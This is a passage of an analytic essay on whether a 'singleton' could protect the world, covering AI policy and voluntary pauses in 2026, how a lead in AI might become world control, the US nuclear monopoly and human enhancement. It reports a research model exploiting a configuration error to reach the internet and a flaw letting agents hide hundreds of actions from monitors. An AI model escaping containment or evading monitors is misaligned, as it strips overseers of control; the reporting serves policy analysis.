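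Democrats won both houses of Congress in the elections of 3 November 2026, and in one exit poll 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that both parties are interested in safety duties for developers of the most advanced models, but cautions that divided government makes any law uncertain. A leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, applies to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. As first written, it would have barred states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. On 19 November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, released an outline under which stricter state laws would survive.

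Legislation could still be too slow for the technology. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who withdrew his own AI safety bill earlier in the year, objected to a proposal to suspend state rules for three years, arguing that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

### Washington and Beijing

No American or European law binds Chinese developers, so diplomacy between the United States and China matters a good deal for premise 2. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it would meet by November. Trump has ordered federal agencies to replace the words "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so the term in the dialogue's name covers ordinary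 AI as well (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026).

In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides would use the dialogue to set up a channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents, exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and keep "human judgment firmly in command". The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes his remarks. Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for AI to always remain under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent later told an interviewer that the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*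 notes that no written statement from the talks contained that agreement.

On the same day, the three leaders issued a written statement on nuclear weapons after a meeting that also included Vladimir Putin. In it, they declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised to discuss how to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, according to Sputnik's *APEC Summit* (2026). The difference from AI probably reflects decades of practice with nuclear diplomacy, and may also reflect how much each side still hopes to gain from AI. Three days before the summit, Washington had issued new rules to restrict remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing objected. Trump said he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI.

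A warning channel is a modest start, but the nuclear regime began similarly. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests that summer. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature five years later. If AI diplomacy moved at the same pace, a comparable treaty would open for signature in about 2031.

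### Markets push companies forward

Investors put a different kind of pressure on AI developers, mostly to move faster. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded over safety concerns, sold shares to the public on 19 November. It raised a record $81.3 billion and ended the day worth about $1.75 trillion, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. Anthropic reported revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026, more than 12 times that of a year earlier.

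The company has also made spending commitments that it can meet only if it keeps growing. AI Central's *The AI Landscape* (2026) counts $518 billion in contracts for future infrastructure in the company's prospectus, while The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) puts its computing commitments at nearly $900 billion. Even the lower figure is more than six times the company's annualized revenue at the end of October, about $81 billion. Goel, in *Inside Anthropic's mega $64 billion IPO*, reports that many of these payments are due even if demand disappoints. A long halt to new models would therefore reduce the company's income while it still owed many of these payments. Its rivals are in a similar position. Primack (2026), in *Anthropic files for its IPO*, observes that revenue across the industry is not keeping pace with spending and that the largest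 companies need more investment.

To protect themselves from shareholders, Anthropic's seven founders have kept just over half of the votes, so outside investors cannot overrule a decision to slow down. On the day of the listing, chief executive Dario Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that the company's systems are safe, and not to bend to business or political pressure (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Voting control makes that promise easier to keep, but the company still has to pay its computing bills.

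Markets can also slow the industry down. AI shares fell sharply in October, and OpenAI reportedly cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to about $20 billion after putting off its stock listing until 2027. But investors were worried about returns, and falling share prices don't favor careful developers. They could even make developers less careful, if a company short of money spends less on safety work or releases a product early to reassure its backers.

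### Promises to pause, and actual pauses

Anthropic's safety policy once included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

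A serious argument for the change is that if the most careful developer stops and the others carry on, the most advanced AI will belong to people who take less care. But the condition fails when every company adopts it. At most one can have a significant lead, so in a close race none would have to stop, which is the same problem Alexander's fish farmers had.

Even so, both companies paused some of their work that summer. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI suspended part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models when a research model exploited a configuration error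 to get limited access to the internet. The company set teams of agents to look for ways out of their closed environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

These pauses are evidence against the most pessimistic view, that competition makes any voluntary halt impossible. They were also minor compared with what a serious danger might require. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted about 25 days in total. Both followed incidents, and both fixed a problem that could have brought the company lawsuits, investigations and angry customers. A business may pause for those reasons out of self-interest alone. It's much less clear that one would pause for months, with a rival close behind, over a danger that hadn't yet harmed anyone.

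OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to resume training frontier AI. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, disclosed on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the groups it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

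Employees may also act as a check, as some did in an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Employers have reason to listen to skilled researchers, who are hard to replace and see things that regulators don't. But a letter isn't binding, and if the most worried employees resign when it fails, the remaining staff will on average be less worried, and the next appeal may have fewer supporters inside.

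### Too slow, or slow to start?

Someone who believes premise 2 can find plenty of support in this record. The members of the Biological Weapons Convention have not added inspections in half a century. Almost four months after the attack on Hugging Face, the EU was still asking how many such incidents there had been. The American response was a set of voluntary commitments, and the most important agreement between Trump and Xi about military AI was unwritten.

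The same events can support the view that institutions act once people can see the danger. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years after scientists reported the ozone hole. Within five months of the July attack, OpenAI had paused training twice, six companies had accepted outside audits, the two leading AI powers had agreed to warn each other of accidents, and American voters had made AI an election issue. Governments have sometimes acted before they saw damage. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, seven years before anyone reported the ozone hole.

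How much a delay matters depends on how fast the danger grows. If a dangerous capability doubles every D months and institutions take L months to respond, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) before they do. With a doubling time of six months, the capability doubles during a six-month delay and grows 16-fold during a two-year delay. CFCs built up slowly, so a two-year gap did little harm. Five years between a hotline and a treaty was tolerable with nuclear weapons because few states could build them, but the same gap might be far too long with AI.

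Both views predict slow action before a scare, so only events after one can show which is right. If institutions respond to visible danger, the companies in the White House accord should have working auditors in early 2027, and at least one audit should lead a company to change its plans. On that view, the EU should also move from questions to inspections, and to a fine or restriction if it finds a breach, and Congress should pass duties that a company cannot drop when a competitor gets close. If premise 2 is right, the deadlines will slip or the audits will stay secret, and interest will fade until the next incident.

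Institutions cannot learn from incidents when the first one would not be survivable, as with Bostrom's single-release germ. The best evidence that they could cope with such dangers would be a burdensome restriction that governments or companies imposed before any accident, kept in force while rivals were gaining on them, and opened to outside inspectors. None of the AI measures of 2026 yet meets all three conditions.

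## How a lead in AI could become control of the world

The usual plan for building a singleton before a rival does, without relying on existing institutions, starts from a lead in AI. The leading group uses its AI to speed up AI research, which widens its lead. It then uses that lead to gain military, cyber or economic superiority, disables rival projects, and prevents new ones from appearing. Premise 4, that a well-meaning group can create a singleton first, is true only if every step works.

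The group seeks a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for world domination. Under Bostrom's definition in *Superintelligence* (2014), the holder must be able to dominate the world, whether or not it does so. The holder must also be able to act as a single agent. Katja Grace (2014) points out in *Superintelligence 7*, a set of notes on the book, that copies of one AI system could together outperform the rest of humanity without giving anyone such an advantage, because different people might control the copies.

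### How a small lead could grow

Leads in important technologies tend to be short. Bostrom compared American and Soviet dates for six strategic technologies of the twentieth century. The gaps ranged from about one month, for sending a person into space, to about 60 months, for missiles with several independently aimed warheads.

Leads in AI fall within that range. OpenAI's GPT-4 stayed ahead of its competitors for about a year after its release in March 2023, but later leaders have usually lost first place within months. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best models anyone could download were about three months behind the best models overall. It later estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. These figures compare only released models, so they exclude any better models that companies are using internally.

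A lead of that size could matter much more in an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI improving AI. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965. A machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a more capable successor, which could do the same.

Suppose a developer is three months ahead of its nearest rival when it gets AI that makes its research run ten times faster. By the time the rival reaches the same point, the leader has made 30 months of ordinary progress. If the AI had only doubled its speed, it would have made six months of progress. A seven-month lead at tenfold speed would produce almost six years of ordinary progress.

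Even a gradual speed-up in research could turn a short lead into a large one. Suppose research speed rose steadily from normal to ten times normal over two years, and a rival followed the same path three months behind. At the end, the rival would be behind by the leader's last three months of work, which equals about 28 months of progress at normal speed. The main difference from a sudden speed-up is that other people would have more time to notice.

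The leader benefits most if AI capability rises slowly at first and then sharply. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI takes nine months to get from human level to the point where it does most of the work of improving itself, and only three more to become a strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead would reach strong superintelligence while its rival was still three months short of the point where improvement speeds up.

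But the rival in the first example is still only three months behind in calendar time. Once its research runs ten times faster, it can cover those 30 months of progress in three months. The leader therefore has to act while the gap lasts, or slow the rival down.

Nobody knows how large the gap would have to be. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) suggest that no single step in capability may give the leader power over someone one step behind. The leader might need to be at level 30 while its competitors are at level 15. The best AI systems of late 2026 are far ahead of those from 30 months earlier, in mid-2024, but a nuclear power with only the older systems would still have ways to defend itself.

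### Will AI research speed itself up?

Models of the feedback loop often use the equation

dA/dt = kAʳ,

where A is AI capability, t is time and k is a constant. If r is 1, capability grows exponentially, by the same percentage each year. If r is above 1, the percentage keeps rising, and the curve reaches infinity at a definite date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. The infinity is a sign that some limit outside the model must take over first.

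In one version, A is the efficiency with which AI researchers use a fixed supply of computing power, so doubling A has the same effect as doubling their number. Then r = 1 + λ − β, where λ measures how much extra researchers help and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The value of λ is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's efforts. Growth runs away only if λ is greater than β.

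The philosopher David Thorstad thinks growth of this kind is unlikely to last. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, he argues that good ideas get harder to find, that the step slowest to improve holds back the rest, and that hardware has physical limits. He adds that exponential increases in computing power have often produced only linear gains in performance, as in chess.

The chess example is weaker than it looks because the same progress in chess programs is linear when measured in Elo ratings and exponential when measured by the more basic quantity behind them. Ord explains that Elo ratings, the usual measure of chess strength, are the logarithm of that quantity, which gives the odds that one player beats another.

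Thorstad's point about the slowest step is harder to answer. If AI made 80% of the work instantaneous and the rest took as long as before, research would run only five times faster. For research to run ten times faster, the steps that AI cannot shorten must take up at most a tenth of the original time. Those steps might include waiting for a training run to finish or for a factory to deliver chips.

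Ord reaches a related conclusion using what he calls the generation time, the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop. He shows that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period. The generation time shrinks this fast in an early model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. If AIs doing the research take two years to double the speed of computers, they then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after it six months, and infinitely many doublings are complete after four years.

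In practice, generation times probably have a minimum. Software that surrounds a model can be redesigned in seconds, but a new way of training models takes months, and a successor to today's chip-making machines might take decades. Ord therefore considers it plausible that growth would accelerate while AI took over the research, settle at a high but constant percentage rate once generation times reached their minimum, and finally level off.

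Whether a group's head start gives it a decisive advantage depends more on how many AI generations fit into that head start than on whether growth in capability ever becomes vertical. If each generation is 20% more capable than the last and takes three months, a three-month head start makes the leader 1.2 times as capable as its rival. If each generation takes one week, the same head start covers 13 generations and makes the leader 1.2¹³, or almost 11, times as capable. The advantage disappears if both sides reach the same ceiling, because the rival gets there three months later.

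AI already does some of this research. Ord lists systems that have found better training algorithms, designed a faster way to multiply matrices, helped write the code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve them. Rendall and colleagues say that coding agents are now crucial to AI engineering, and think that the early stages of an intelligence explosion may have begun. These examples show that the loop exists but are little evidence of its strength, because a company can hand most of its coding to AI and still wait just as long for results. Ord warns that short-run measurements can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. He suggests that governments require the leading companies to report their generation times.

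*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey led by Katja Grace, asked AI researchers about the argument that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years. The typical respondent gave the argument a 41–60% chance of being broadly correct, which had barely changed since 2016. That is a lot of support for such a dramatic claim, but the researchers were judging a hypothetical future and could not test the argument.

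### Turning a lead into power

Even much better AI gives its owners power only if they can use it against people who resist. In a note that Grace published alongside her own, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano observed that new technologies usually spread, because an invention is worth more when more people use it. A small group that kept an invention to itself would still do research more slowly than the rest of the world, unless the invention made up for the group's smaller size. He estimated that a team with a budget of $1 billion would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else.

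That was in 2014, and AI companies have since grown much larger. On the same assumptions, a company with $81 billion a year to spend, equal to Anthropic's annualized revenue at the end of October 2026, would need about a 120-fold rise. That is still an enormous jump, but the starting point is no longer a tiny group with almost nothing.

One reader replied to Christiano that the group would not have to outproduce the whole economy. It might only have to defeat the armies of the leading countries, or steal resources faster than others could create them. Christiano thought AI looked better suited to production than to war, which needs a lot of equipment and personnel. He also thought a government was more likely to seize a dominant company's assets than the company was to seize the world's. His argument suggests that a company would need a state's backing, or would have to act before any state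 understood what the company had.

Other readers cited the conquests of Mexico and Peru, where a few hundred Spaniards defeated empires of millions. The Spaniards had better weapons, but they also had many local allies, and smallpox and other diseases killed huge numbers of their opponents. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo answered that an AI could find allies too, for instance by advising one side in a war between humans. Allies make conquest by a small force easier to imagine, but the outcome would then depend on people the conqueror does not fully control.

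Cyberattacks would probably be the fastest way to use a lead, since software needs no factories. They could also directly target rival AI projects. An economic advantage would work more slowly, because other countries could refuse to trade or could tax and confiscate the leader's foreign assets. Military superiority would be the most reliable basis for lasting control, but against a nuclear power it would require a way to stop a retaliatory strike.

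### Four plans for using a lead

Yudkowsky's proposal, a "pivotal act", would require the least of the AI. It is a single action, taken with advanced AI, that lastingly removes the danger of others building dangerous AI. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he gave the example of an AI that destroys all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, though this was not his actual plan. He reasoned that whoever first built AGI safely would have little time before someone less careful built it too. An AI that performed one limited task might also be easier to make safe than one that governed the world. But he thought nobody knew how to make even the limited kind safe, and he has since called for a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI development.

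In a 2012 article, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel asked whether humanity should build an "AI Nanny", a system somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots. It would stop anyone from developing technologies that threatened humanity, but strong built-in restraints would keep it from changing its goals or rapidly making itself smarter. Within 200 years it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent successor. Goertzel presented this as a possibility worth studying. *Narrow AI Nanny* describes a variant based on specialised AI that cannot improve itself, and says it would most likely originate in the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower.

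Aschenbrenner's plan gives the leading role to a state. He wrote in 2024 that superintelligence would bring "a decisive economic and military advantage", and compared a lead of one to three years to the advantage American-led forces had over Iraq in 1991. The United States would first make its own systems safe, then offer China and other countries a share of the peaceful benefits if they accepted limits on dangerous uses of AI. It would have the power to enforce those limits. A lead of only a few months might leave no time to make the systems safe.

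In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies secure its supply of chips, expand its AI systems quickly, and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries for as long as possible. After gaining military superiority, the coalition would offer to share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it, until its remaining opponents were so isolated that they preferred to join. He said the coalition's advantage might be temporary.

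The Nanny would clearly be a singleton while it lasted. A pivotal act would need to leave behind something that could stop people from making new chips, and the longer whatever it left had to work, the more it would resemble a permanent authority. Aschenbrenner's United States would be a singleton only if other states could neither refuse its terms nor later escape them. Amodei's coalition could dominate the world without meeting Bostrom's definition if its members could block each other or break away. Both national strategies leave more room for bargaining than Yudkowsky's or Goertzel's, so they might succeed with a smaller advantage.

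### How rivals could keep up or hold out

A rival could steal the leader's AI. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, experts generally place AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of security, where only level 5 protects against a determined attack by a well-resourced state. A rival can also use distillation, which means training its own model on the answers the leader's model gives, and requires no break-in. Catching up is also often easier than pushing ahead.

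Theft would help rivals less during an intelligence explosion. If the leader's research ran at ten times normal speed, a thief who needed six weeks to get a stolen model working would start out 60 weeks of ordinary progress behind. The thief would also need enough chips to run large numbers of AI researchers. Bostrom compares the leader to a racing cyclist whose followers benefit from his slipstream until they drop too far back. A leader with very capable AI might also use it to improve security, and AI workers wouldn't sell the leader's secrets. These replies work only if the explosion is fast, and the leader would have to protect its systems before the explosion began.

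The slow pace of manufacturing may be a greater obstacle. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who judged from earlier technologies that countries were rather unlikely to turn advances in AI into military dominance quickly. On this view, military strength depends largely on having enough of the most important weapons, such as drones, and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow. Even with a perfect design, a country would need time to assemble the materials, machines and workers. Wu (2022) adds in a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, that a means of resistance usually takes less time to develop than a means of domination. A supporter of the lead strategy can reply that robots could eventually build more robots, but a three-month lead might end before the first new factory opened.

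Destroying a rival's projects by force would also be difficult. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* considers whether the United States and China could credibly threaten to disable each other's AI programmes. It concludes that neither could strike hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and neither would know enough about the other's progress to tell when to strike. A country that wanted to use its lead to take sole control would face the same problems, unless its AI had already given it a better weapon.

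Nuclear deterrence is the strongest barrier to world control. Rendall and colleagues report fears that AI could find an adversary's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make a perfect missile defence possible. But in an essay in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. He thinks a country could protect its arsenal with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

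The arithmetic supports Fearon as long as the attacker has to stop each weapon separately. If a country has 200 warheads and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of stopping each one, the chance of stopping all of them is only about 13%. To have a 90% chance of stopping them all, the attacker would need to stop each one with a probability of about 99.95%. But a flaw in the systems that transmit launch orders could let the attacker disable the whole arsenal at once. Countries can reduce that danger with separate systems and crews who can act if communications fail, so the attacker would have to be sure it had found every way to give the order.

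One reply is that people cannot judge what a superintelligence could do. Rendall and colleagues suggest that speculating about whether it could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. This is a fair reason not to be certain that deterrence would survive, but a poor basis for a strategy, because a government that attacked and was wrong might lose its cities.

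Fearon also expects AGI to put weapons of mass destruction within reach of more people and to damage social cohesion. If he is right, a lead in AI would not give the leader control of the world, and the dangers that the singleton was supposed to remove would get worse. Even a large lead would be useless to a group that had lost control of its own AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think such a loss of control is more likely if the intelligence explosion is fast.

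### The American nuclear monopoly

A similar strategy has had one real test. The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949, so for 49 months only the United States had the most destructive weapon ever made. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* describes two ways the United States might have used that monopoly to gain lasting control. It could have attacked any country that tried to build a bomb, or bargained for a world government with sole possession of nuclear weapons.

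The philosopher Bertrand Russell combined the two. In articles and speeches between 1945 and 1948, he argued that another world war in which both sides used atomic weapons could destroy civilisation, and that only an international authority with a monopoly on these weapons could prevent such a war. He wanted the United States and its allies to invite the Soviet Union to join the authority, and to be ready to threaten war if it refused. He expected Stalin to give way. By the late 1950s, when both sides had hydrogen bombs, Russell was campaigning for nuclear disarmament.

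His case closely resembles the protective argument. He thought that ordinary diplomacy could not contain the weapon, that the chance to impose a solution would soon pass, and that American domination would be better than the likely alternatives. The mathematician John von Neumann went further and favoured a preventive attack.

The American government tried a gentler approach. In June 1946 its representative Bernard Baruch proposed that a UN agency own or control all dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines to reactors. The agency would have inspectors, and no country could veto punishment for violations. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and insisted on keeping its veto. America's allies had a majority at the UN, so Stalin had reason to expect the agency to serve American interests. The UN's atomic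 energy commission approved the plan in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

The nuclear monopoly gave the United States less power than it appeared to. The country had nine bombs in mid-1946 and 13 a year later. Dozens of technicians needed about two days to assemble each one, and only around 30 aircraft could carry them. The Soviet Union had survived the loss of a vast territory and millions of soldiers in 1941 and 1942, and its army could have responded to an attack by advancing into Western Europe. By mid-1948 the United States had about 50 bombs, enough to do terrible damage but probably not enough to occupy and control a country that large.

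American leaders also had little wish to use their advantage in this way. Voters wanted the troops home, and a surprise attack on a recent ally would have been hard to justify to them. Bostrom lists several reasons why a human organisation might hold back from world domination even if it could achieve it, including moral limits, aversion to risk and disagreement about what to do. He thinks these would restrain an AI less. Under strategies that keep people in charge, such as Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's, those people would have to overcome the same hesitation, perhaps in only a few months.

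Spies shortened the lead as well. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the American bomb programme, passed details of the plutonium bomb to Moscow, and the first Soviet device was nearly a copy of it. American intelligence had thought 1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, so anyone waiting for the perfect moment to use the monopoly would have expected it to last about four years longer than it did.

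A lead in AI might grow every month because AI could help its owner develop better AI. The American lead in atomic bombs did not grow this way, since the bombs did not help physicists invent better ones. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* claims that the winner's monopoly on AGI would be almost endless. But to keep that monopoly, the winner would have to stop every other country from finishing its own AGI. Faster progress would not do this by itself, and the United States never found an acceptable way to stop the Soviet Union from building an atomic bomb.

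It could also be harder to tell who was ahead in AI. American and British aircraft detected the 1949 Soviet test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* notes that some senior officials in Washington still refused to believe the monopoly was over until they saw more evidence. An AI breakthrough would leave no fallout to collect. A government might miss its opportunity because it didn't know how far ahead it was, or threaten a rival that had already caught up.

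## Human enhancement as a route to protection

Instead of building an AI to protect the world, a group might use human enhancement to produce people wiser than anyone alive today and rely on them to keep the world safe. The idea appeals to some writers because an enhanced person would start with human feelings and habits, whereas nobody yet knows how to give a machine goals that people can trust. But enhancement would take much longer than most plans based on AI, and it is less obvious how it would lead to control of the world.

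### The case for creating posthumans

In "Ship of Fools", a 2009 essay for the online magazine The Global Spiral, the philosopher Mark Walker defends transhumanism, the view that people can and ought to use technology to improve human biology. This would eventually produce posthumans, who would be smarter, happier, longer-lived and more virtuous than humans. First Things' *Saving Humanity, One Chip at a Time?* quotes his admission that creating them may be "a very dangerous social experiment". He thinks not trying is more dangerous, because a future with only humans will probably end in extinction.

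Walker fears that biotechnology will let more and more people do enormous harm, and he compares three responses. Under the one he calls "steady-as-she-goes", people keep developing powerful technology but do not use it on themselves. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama favours this because he believes equal rights depend on a shared human nature. Walker objects that research for peaceful ends would still produce the means to destroy civilisation, and that Fukuyama does not explain how to control those means.

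Another response is relinquishment, or giving up a dangerous field such as genetic engineering. Walker argues that people would have to destroy all of the field's tools and knowledge to be completely safe. Alcohol prohibition failed in the United States partly because so many people had the knowledge and equipment to brew, and amateur biologists now have the knowledge and equipment for genetic engineering. Countries with advanced laboratories would also refuse to give them up unless they were sure that everyone else would.

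The remaining option is to create posthumans. Walker thinks fears about technology are ultimately fears of stupidity and viciousness, so the best leaders for a dangerous period would be the brightest and most virtuous beings available. But he understates the case for relinquishment by considering only its most complete form. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has helped limit the number of nuclear states without eliminating knowledge of nuclear physics.

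His conclusion does not depend on optimism about technology. *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future* (Verdoux, 2009) combines that conclusion with the view that progress is largely an illusion. Philippe Verdoux was a pen name of Torres, who later proposed the supersingleton. The paper argues that people's health declined after they took up farming, and that many celebrated inventions only repair damage done by earlier ones. It also counts one or two kinds of existential risk before 1945 and 23 in Bostrom's 2002 list. A longer list does not prove that total danger has grown, as Verdoux partly concedes, but the paper also cites several experts who put the chance of extinction at 25% or more over the coming centuries.

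Verdoux accepts that enhancement would make self-destruction more likely, since it requires the same dangerous technologies, but argues that the alternatives would be worse. Bans would drive research underground, where amateurs would take less care than professional scientists. A return to hunting and gathering would cause mass starvation. Verdoux therefore considers enhancement the least unsafe choice, and suggests that people with better minds might understand the dangers better.

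Verdoux's argument by elimination is weakened by leaving out narrower controls, such as Bostrom's suggestion that a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order. *Rational Capitulationism* (Torres, 2009) calls the endorsement of enhancement tentative and rejects broad bans as "entirely implausible". That is a reason to expect that countries will not adopt bans, but it does not show that the world would be in more danger if they did.

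### Would better people be less dangerous?

Walker also claims that posthumans probably would not have much more capacity for evil than humans have now or will have soon. He reasons that once people can destroy civilisation, they can do little more harm. But the risk also depends on how many people can do it and how many of them want to. If enhancement multiplied the number of people able to build a lethal germ by five and halved the share of them who wished to use one, the expected number of attackers would be two and a half times as high. Walker could reply that the number of capable people will grow anyway, in which case even a modest improvement in their motives would help.

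A reply in the magazine The New Atlantis denies that evil has any such upper limit. Neuroscience could provide new ways to inflict pain and degradation, and some transhumanists want to redesign nature. The destruction of civilisation might therefore not be the worst possible outcome.

The same reply calls Walker's argument close to a tautology. If enhancement produces wiser and more virtuous beings, then such beings will exist, but that does not show that enhancement will produce them. Such beings might also replace human civilisation instead of leading it through danger. And humans might not recognise posthuman virtue, just as a cat does not understand that its owner is helping it by limiting its food.

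Human enhancement raises a problem for the premise that the singleton would stay benign. People can judge a slightly enhanced person by familiar standards, but those standards become less useful as enhancement goes further, until trusting a posthuman is nearly as hard as trusting a machine. Enhancement strong enough to provide much protection would therefore be harder to supervise than weaker enhancement.

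Walker's supporters can fairly point out that better minds could help everyone. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* describes the philosopher Allen Buchanan's argument that enhanced people would speed up science and help reduce threats such as pandemics and climate change. These benefits would reach unenhanced people and would not require posthumans to govern anyone.

### Why more intelligence might increase the danger

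Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, two other philosophers who support enhancement, worry about raising intelligence without improving morals. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), they argue that human morality evolved in small groups with simple tools. People now live in huge societies, and millions of them may soon have weapons that could end life on Earth. Cognitive enhancement, which improves thinking and memory, would speed up the science behind such weapons. They therefore call for moral bioenhancement, the use of genetic or other biological means to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice.

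Their argument relies on the claim that it is easier to harm than to benefit. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but few ever get the chance to save as many. A life also depends on many conditions, so removing one can end it, while protecting one cannot guarantee that it continues. The extreme case is what they call Ultimate Harm, an act that makes worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever, whereas no single act could ensure that such life continues forever.

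The philosopher John Harris rejects this asymmetry. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), he gives the example of Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who helped stop a bomber on a flight carrying 290 people in December 2009. He also points to smallpox vaccination, which saves lives year after year. Persson and Savulescu reply that such rescues are possible only when a threat exists and someone is in a position to stop it. They add that eradicating smallpox took ten years of worldwide work, whereas terrorists could release a modified virus at major airports much faster.

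Persson and Savulescu have the stronger argument where one attack could end everything. But the fact that killing is easier than saving does not by itself show that cognitive enhancement is dangerous overall. Killing has always been easier, and populations have still grown, partly because far more people work to prevent harm than to cause it. Cleverer scientists would also develop vaccines faster and make fewer catastrophic mistakes. Harris stresses that accidents and incompetence may be as dangerous as malice, and moral enhancement would do little about asteroids or honest miscalculation.

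Many readers took Persson and Savulescu to mean that moral enhancement must come before cognitive enhancement. In 2008 they had written that faster science would make matters worse in one respect until effective moral enhancement existed. Harris accused them of wanting to put cognitive enhancement on hold, which he said would sacrifice lives that faster research could save. They denied this in 2011, arguing that cleverer scientists might be needed to discover moral enhancement in time.

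Gordon and Ragonese point out in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* that delaying cognitive enhancement would be self-defeating, because it would delay moral enhancement too. J. Adam Carter and Emma Gordon argue in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* that the two aims are hard to separate, since thinking well depends partly on certain moral goods. This leaves a case for putting more research into moral enhancement, which Persson and Savulescu admit is "not imminent" and may come too late.

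### Freedom, standards and universal use

Harris fears that moral bioenhancement would take away the freedom to do wrong. He quotes John Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God describes humans as "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris argues that an act is virtuous only if the person could have chosen otherwise. He hopes he would choose freedom over survival if he had to.

Persson and Savulescu answer that a morally enhanced person would act for the same reasons as a good person does today. If people can be free even though causes fully determine their choices, enhancement only changes which choices those causes produce. If freedom requires that causes do not fully determine choices, enhancement can never control people completely. In that case, however, people could still resist the enhancement, so it could not guarantee that nobody would ever launch an attack.

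Persson and Savulescu have imagined a "God Machine", a computer that predicts people's decisions and blocks the atrocious ones. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), they argue that it would leave people extensive freedom, and that protecting victims justifies the limits it imposes. Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, notes that critics still have to explain why the freedom to do wrong is worth more than the good behaviour lost by preserving it.

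In *Better living through chemistry*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow replies that people would be unfree under the God Machine even if it never interfered with them, because they would live under someone else's power. He also expects that people would be far more likely to use such technology for ill than for good. A machine that could stop any atrocity anywhere would already be a singleton, or the tool of one, so it would raise all the same problems of control and trust.

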